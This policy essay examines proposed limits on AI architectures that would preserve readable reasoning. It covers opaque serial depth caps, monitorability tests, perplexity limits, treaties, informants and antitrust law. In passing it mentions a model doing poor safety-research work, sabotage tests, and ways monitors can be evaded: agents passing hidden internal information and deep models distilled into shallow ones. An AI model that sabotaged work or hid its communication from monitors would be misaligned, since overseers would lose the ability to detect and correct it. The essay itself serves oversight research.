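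In 2026, AI safety researchers argued online about whether companies should promise to avoid certain architectures or to keep their models monitorable whatever the architecture. One researcher proposed a rule that a company could use a new model internally only if a monitor could still catch the model attempting secret sabotage when testers pushed it to do so. The company could choose any architecture, and its monitor could use whatever tools the company relied on in practice.

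This rule should suit people who disagree about latent reasoning. A company that thinks it can learn to read a model's internal numbers can prove it by passing the test. Any company that fails can improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the failure. The rule would also catch declines in monitorability that have nothing to do with architecture.

Another participant objected that safety staff would struggle to win an argument about a model the company had already trained. Suppose training costs 300 under either design, and the company expects to earn 500 from a model with the riskier design and 450 from one with the safer design. Before training, choosing the safer design costs the company 50. If it trains the riskier model and the model fails the test, switching means spending another 300 to earn 450, which is 350 worse than releasing the model it has. The company would then have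 a strong motive to dispute the test, or to adjust the model just enough to pass. A rule on designs would require the company to choose before training, when it has much less to gain from the riskier design.

The objector added that tests check only for misbehaviour that somebody has thought of, while a person reading a chain of thought may notice something unexpected. Astra's poor work on safety research supports the point about tests, because staff noticed it before OpenAI had a test for it. It doesn't support the point about reading the chain of thought, which seldom revealed the problem.

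Defenders of a rule on results replied that companies are easier to persuade to drop a design once there is evidence against it. That is probably true, but the evidence may come late. Suppose two designs start level, and the amount of work a model can do without writing anything grows by 20 per cent with each release under the old design and 35 per cent under the new one. After one release the new design is 12.5 per cent ahead. If tests can reliably detect only a 50 per cent difference, they will miss the gap until the fourth release. By then the company may have built its tools and later models around the new design.

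A rule on designs also has to define what it forbids, and one participant doubted that anyone could write such a rule and apply it consistently. Another thought that a ban on designs with unlimited hidden depth could be mathematically precise. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research estimates opaque serial depth as roughly

*L* × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17),

where *L* is again the number of layers, *D* the length of each token's list of numbers and *T* the number of tokens. A model with 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per token and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 9,300. Redwood knows of no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000. If the parties made 17,000 the limit, it would work as follows.

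| Design | Approximate depth | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers | 9,300 | yes |
| 180 layers, real or looped | 16,740 | yes |
| 100 layers, all run twice | 18,600 | no |
| 100 layers with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 9.3 million | no |

Developers could argue about loops close to the line, but hardly about full latent reasoning.

The objector suggested adopting both a depth limit and a monitoring test, which seems the best arrangement. The limit would stop a company from paying for a model that was likely to fail the test, and the test would catch some of what the limit missed. For example, automated research might find a design that stayed within the limit but let AI agents pass internal numbers to one another.

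### Matching the agreement to the monitorability tax

The more companies lose by keeping an agreement, the stronger it needs to be. Delaney and colleagues compare the monitorability tax with the benefit to society of readable reasoning to choose between voluntary agreements among companies, national rules and international agreements. If the tax is small, a company loses little by complying, so a voluntary agreement may hold. If the tax is larger, a company that cheated could undercut its rivals, so a government would need to make the rule compulsory. But a national rule leaves foreign competitors free to use the cheaper design. If that design is much cheaper, only an international agreement will remove the temptation to use it.

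Nobody can measure how much efficiency developers would give up by keeping reasoning readable until someone has built a latent-reasoning model that beats the best ordinary ones. The researchers who made the proposal informally asked technical AI safety specialists how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reached human level. The median estimate was ten times, though the answers varied enormously. One of the researchers guessed that developers would probably abandon readable reasoning if latent reasoning were more than about three times as efficient.

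In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, and that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2. A tenfold advantage would equal about two years of such progress and exceed the gain from the transformer. The informal estimate was for full latent reasoning, so it does not conflict with the modest gains that others expect from a few loops.

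If automated research gradually raised the tax, a law, and later a treaty, might be needed to keep companies within the agreed limits. Treaties take a long time to negotiate, so Delaney and colleagues want governments to build the means of verification now, whatever the tax turns out to be. They also want outside researchers to work on ways of monitoring the next architectures, in case the attempt to preserve current ones fails.

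### Reports on depth and monitorability

Nine days after the news report about Astra's design, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (Redwood Research, 2026) recommended that companies regularly publish the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research.

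A company could state each depth as a multiple of a published model's depth, calculating both in the same way. It could then disclose that its model was, for example, twice as deep as a well-known open one without revealing how its model was built. Outside verifiers might not need to see the architecture either. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the published figure was false.

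Redwood also wants companies to publish their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests. Each company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally it would also disclose roughly how much of its research computing power and how many of its researchers it devotes to such designs.

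These reports would have settled part of the argument about Astra, because critics could have compared Pachocki's "factor of two" with a figure calculated by a public method. They would also cover outsiders that release open-weight models, even without their consent, since anyone can work out the depth of a published model. But the reports would not reduce the gain from a better design, and Redwood proposes no maximum depth.

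Reports every six months may also be too infrequent, because a company that adopted a forbidden design just after one report could have six months before the next. In the earlier example of hidden cheating, patient firms could tolerate 25 months of delay, but firms that expected the race to end soon could tolerate only four. Redwood suggests an extra review whenever a new method greatly increases a model's depth, but a cheating company would be unlikely to request one.

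Measuring depth can miss some dangerous changes. Agents that share parts of their internal memory can exchange hidden information with only a small increase in measured depth. A company could also train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, and the shallow model might inherit some of the deep model's dangers. Redwood suggests that companies disclose both practices.

#### Measuring monitorability itself

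*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that developers report four indicators. Naturalness is whether the model's written reasoning reads like ordinary language, and faithfulness is whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Detection is how much misbehaviour a monitor catches, and uplift is how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than without it.

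Uplift is the most revealing of these for an architecture limit, because it measures what the parties would make sacrifices to protect. It can be negative, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor, where it was minus 32 percentage points.

The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company had reported all four indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them. The scheme is therefore practical. Its weakness is that companies would learn the results only after training, when they have most reason to present them favourably.

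### Perplexity as a shared limit

A limit on perplexity, the shared measure that Pachocki proposed in November, would restrict how capable models become instead of how they are built. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the scores as log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores correspond to these typical probabilities:

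| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date.

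An agreed cap on how well models may predict text could reduce the gain from breaking limits on architecture. If a forbidden design helps a model predict text better, a developer that uses it reaches the cap sooner but then has to stop, and its rivals can catch up using permitted designs. The developer would still have a cheaper model, so it would keep some incentive to break the limits.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own proposal:

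- Developers use different test data and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It ignores advances made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, small improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence.

Microsoft has partly solved the problem of comparing models. According to thezvi, OpenAI let Microsoft test its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data. The model splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI's models do, so its score of 0.819 is directly comparable with theirs. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other developers might report bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model splits text. They would also need shared test data, and someone would have to keep it out of everyone's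 training data.

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit, as a limit on architecture, is that it doesn't cover changes made after pretraining. A developer could pretrain a model to exactly the agreed score and then add latent reasoning through further training, as COCONUT did. A perplexity limit might even encourage this by closing off other ways to improve the model. The parties would therefore need a depth limit as well.

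There may not be much time to reach an agreement on AI architecture. OpenAI attributes most of its recent progress in pretraining to long-term research and investment, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

### Proposals for states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. MIRI, an American non-profit, thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia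 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms would soon make limits on computation ineffective. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in about four years a training run of 10²² operations will achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. A breakthrough as large as the transformer would shorten that time by nearly two years, and might come without warning.

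Governments would ban research that advanced general AI towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. They would check compliance through intelligence agencies, informants and interviews with researchers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, such as those on an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

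A list of approved methods is the part of this proposal most relevant to architecture. Any design that automated research discovered would be forbidden until the parties approved it, which would avoid much of the argument about which designs are readable. But the list would also delay any designs that were safer than today's.

#### What the monitors could miss

Small experiments would be hard to detect. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 chips could train the best design from the search by Liu and colleagues in about 30 hours, using far fewer than 10²² operations. Converting DeepSeek-V3.2 to latent reasoning would use about 4 × 10²² operations if it took 1 per cent of the original computation, so it would need approval. But a group that didn't seek approval could do it on 16 unmonitored chips in about eleven weeks.

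The plan proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore have to rely mainly on watching people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. This small number makes monitoring easier only while the research needs those people. If AI agents can search for designs under the direction of someone less skilled, there will be more people to watch and fewer participants who could report violations. This is one reason MIRI wants to stop AI progress before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that new capabilities or methods could make their plan less effective.

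The proposal does more than most to persuade other countries to join. Those that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face export controls and sanctions, and members might take stronger measures against a state working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the necessary political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

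#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating its rivals through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and in extreme cases by attacking its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

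Under a threat of attack, the parties would not have to agree on which research to forbid, and an outsider would face the same threat as everyone else. The threat reduces the gain from racing, because a state may lose its lead before benefiting from it. But the threat works best against large, visible projects. An attack on a data centre does not destroy a design that engineers have copied elsewhere, and a new architecture might produce a breakthrough without any new construction.

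A state would also have to decide whether a rival's sudden progress came from a dangerous design. It could easily be wrong, as in the earlier example of a jump in capability, and might attack a rival that had broken no promise. Deterrence is therefore a poor way to enforce an architecture limit, though fear of sabotage might persuade states to negotiate one.

### Informants and embedded evaluators

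The Redwood and MIRI proposals both rely partly on informants, and protecting informants could partly make up for automation leaving fewer engineers to act as witnesses. If protection raised each engineer's chance of reporting a forbidden project from the 1 per cent assumed earlier to 10 per cent, a team of ten would have a 65 per cent chance of exposing it. A team of two would have a 19 per cent chance, so protection becomes less useful as teams shrink.

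Redwood's plan gives employees somewhere to report violations, which is cheaper than offering a reward and less likely to tempt them into false reports. A natural addition would be an amnesty for the first person to come forward, which made people in the cartel experiment far more likely to report. But an engineer would probably also want protection from trade-secret lawsuits and some assurance of finding another job.

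Embedded evaluators could find a violation without waiting for an informant. Amodei wants them to assess training processes as well as finished models. An evaluator who saw the plans for a training run could spot a forbidden design before the company had paid for the run. Evaluators could also check a company's depth figures and hear directly from its staff.

Evaluators would greatly shorten the time it takes to detect violations at companies that gave them full access. However, a company could run a forbidden project on computers that its evaluators never saw, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly given evaluators less access than they promised. Evaluators also do nothing to restrain developers outside the agreement. They are most useful if governments require every leading developer to admit them and protect employees who tell them where to look.

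### Rewards for keeping a limit

Detection deters only parties that have something to lose. Proposals for AI agreements already include some incentives to comply, though usually for agreements broader than a limit on architecture. Other incentives are drawn only from analogies.

| Incentive | Proposed for AI? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to computing infrastructure | Yes, by Scher and colleagues for states that join | Worth little to a party that already has enough chips |
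| Market access for members, or sanctions on others | Yes, for international agreements | Members also lose trade |
| Shared discoveries through a joint AI project | Yes, as an alternative to racing | Members may contribute their weakest ideas |
| A pool of licences for permitted designs | No proposal has come to light; the car makers' patent pool is an analogy | The most advanced party gains least |
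| A fund that pays for compliance | No proposal for architecture has come to light; the Montreal fund is an analogy | Others may threaten to defect in order to be paid |
| Deposits forfeited for cheating | No proposal has come to light; the idea comes from the earlier models | The party has to accept the monitor's verdict |

Governments could encourage university groups and start-ups to join an agreement by offering them computing power, which they have little of. If governments provided it in monitored facilities, they could also check what members were training and detect violations sooner. The offer would do little to attract a company that already has hundreds of thousands of chips.

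Developers could give partners early access to a model in return for keeping to an agreed limit on architecture research. AI companies already offer similar access for other purposes. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses AI to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, received exclusive access to the model Mythos Preview, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article. However, a partner could take the access and still break the limit.

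A pool of licences seems the most promising of the untried ideas, because expulsion would be a believable punishment. Suppose five developers each make discoveries worth 1 a year to every member of the pool. If the others expel a developer that cheats, it loses 4 a year, while each of them loses only 1. Under the repeated-game models, the other developers would have to punish the cheat by adopting a design they thought dangerous.

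The pool would also help permitted designs keep up with forbidden ones, but its value would depend on who made the discoveries. A developer whose own automated research produced most of them would lose little by leaving the pool, and might also be the most likely to find a better forbidden design. A large deposit would deter that developer more than the pool would, provided the developer could not refuse to pay it.

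### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law might prevent American companies from signing an architecture limit. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

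The choice between these approaches would probably decide a case about an AI slowdown. Holland & Knight doubts that a safety justification could save an agreement that a court saw as a plain restriction on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

A court could see an architecture limit as much like the American car makers' agreement. In a similar and more recent case, described in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined car makers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

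Lawyers disagree about how much it matters that the technology AI developers would hold back is dangerous. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent catastrophes promote competition and are lawful because the restrictions support a legitimate joint activity. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have harmed their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures that would delay releases only as a consequence.

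Companies that agree to limit their research risk being sued. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new case challenges alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. Some of the proposals are therefore legally safer than others. A company can admit evaluators, publish the depth of its models or renounce a design without any agreement with competitors. A shared monitoring test would leave each company free to choose its design, though a promise not to release models that failed could still attract scrutiny. A joint ban on designs would carry the most legal risk, although it has the advantage of ruling designs out before they are trained. Firms that tried to keep outsiders out of the market would face further legal trouble, so governments would have to apply that kind of pressure.

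#### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei wants the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Talking about safety carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

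Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, finds it suspicious that companies want both new regulations and an exemption, because the two together could protect them from competition. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind such an exemption. An architecture agreement would need to address his objection, because smaller developers are among the outsiders it has to bring in. Letting them help write the definitions and use the permitted designs cheaply would make the agreement harder to dismiss as a cartel.

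Officials could offer companies more certainty without a new law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A similar statement could cover warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, and perhaps depth figures shared through an independent monitor. It might not cover agreements on the pace of development or product design.

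Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which its antitrust division states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. These letters are weak protection for an agreement meant to last for years. The department relaunched them in July 2026 and in August withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also would not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing.

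Congress could provide more antitrust protection. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. An exemption for sharing information would help developers warn one another about a dangerous design, but would not let them agree to abandon it. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a debate on whether safety cooperation needs special protection at all.

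The surest solution would be for a government to impose the limit. Each company would then be bound by law and would not need an agreement with its competitors. Companies could still ask for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally permits joint lobbying.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. The bill does not limit architecture, but Congress could build on it by adding opaque serial depth to the information that developers must publish and later setting a maximum. Such a law would bind every developer that the United States can regulate, including those that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. It would not bind laboratories in China, so the American government would still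 have to negotiate for their cooperation.
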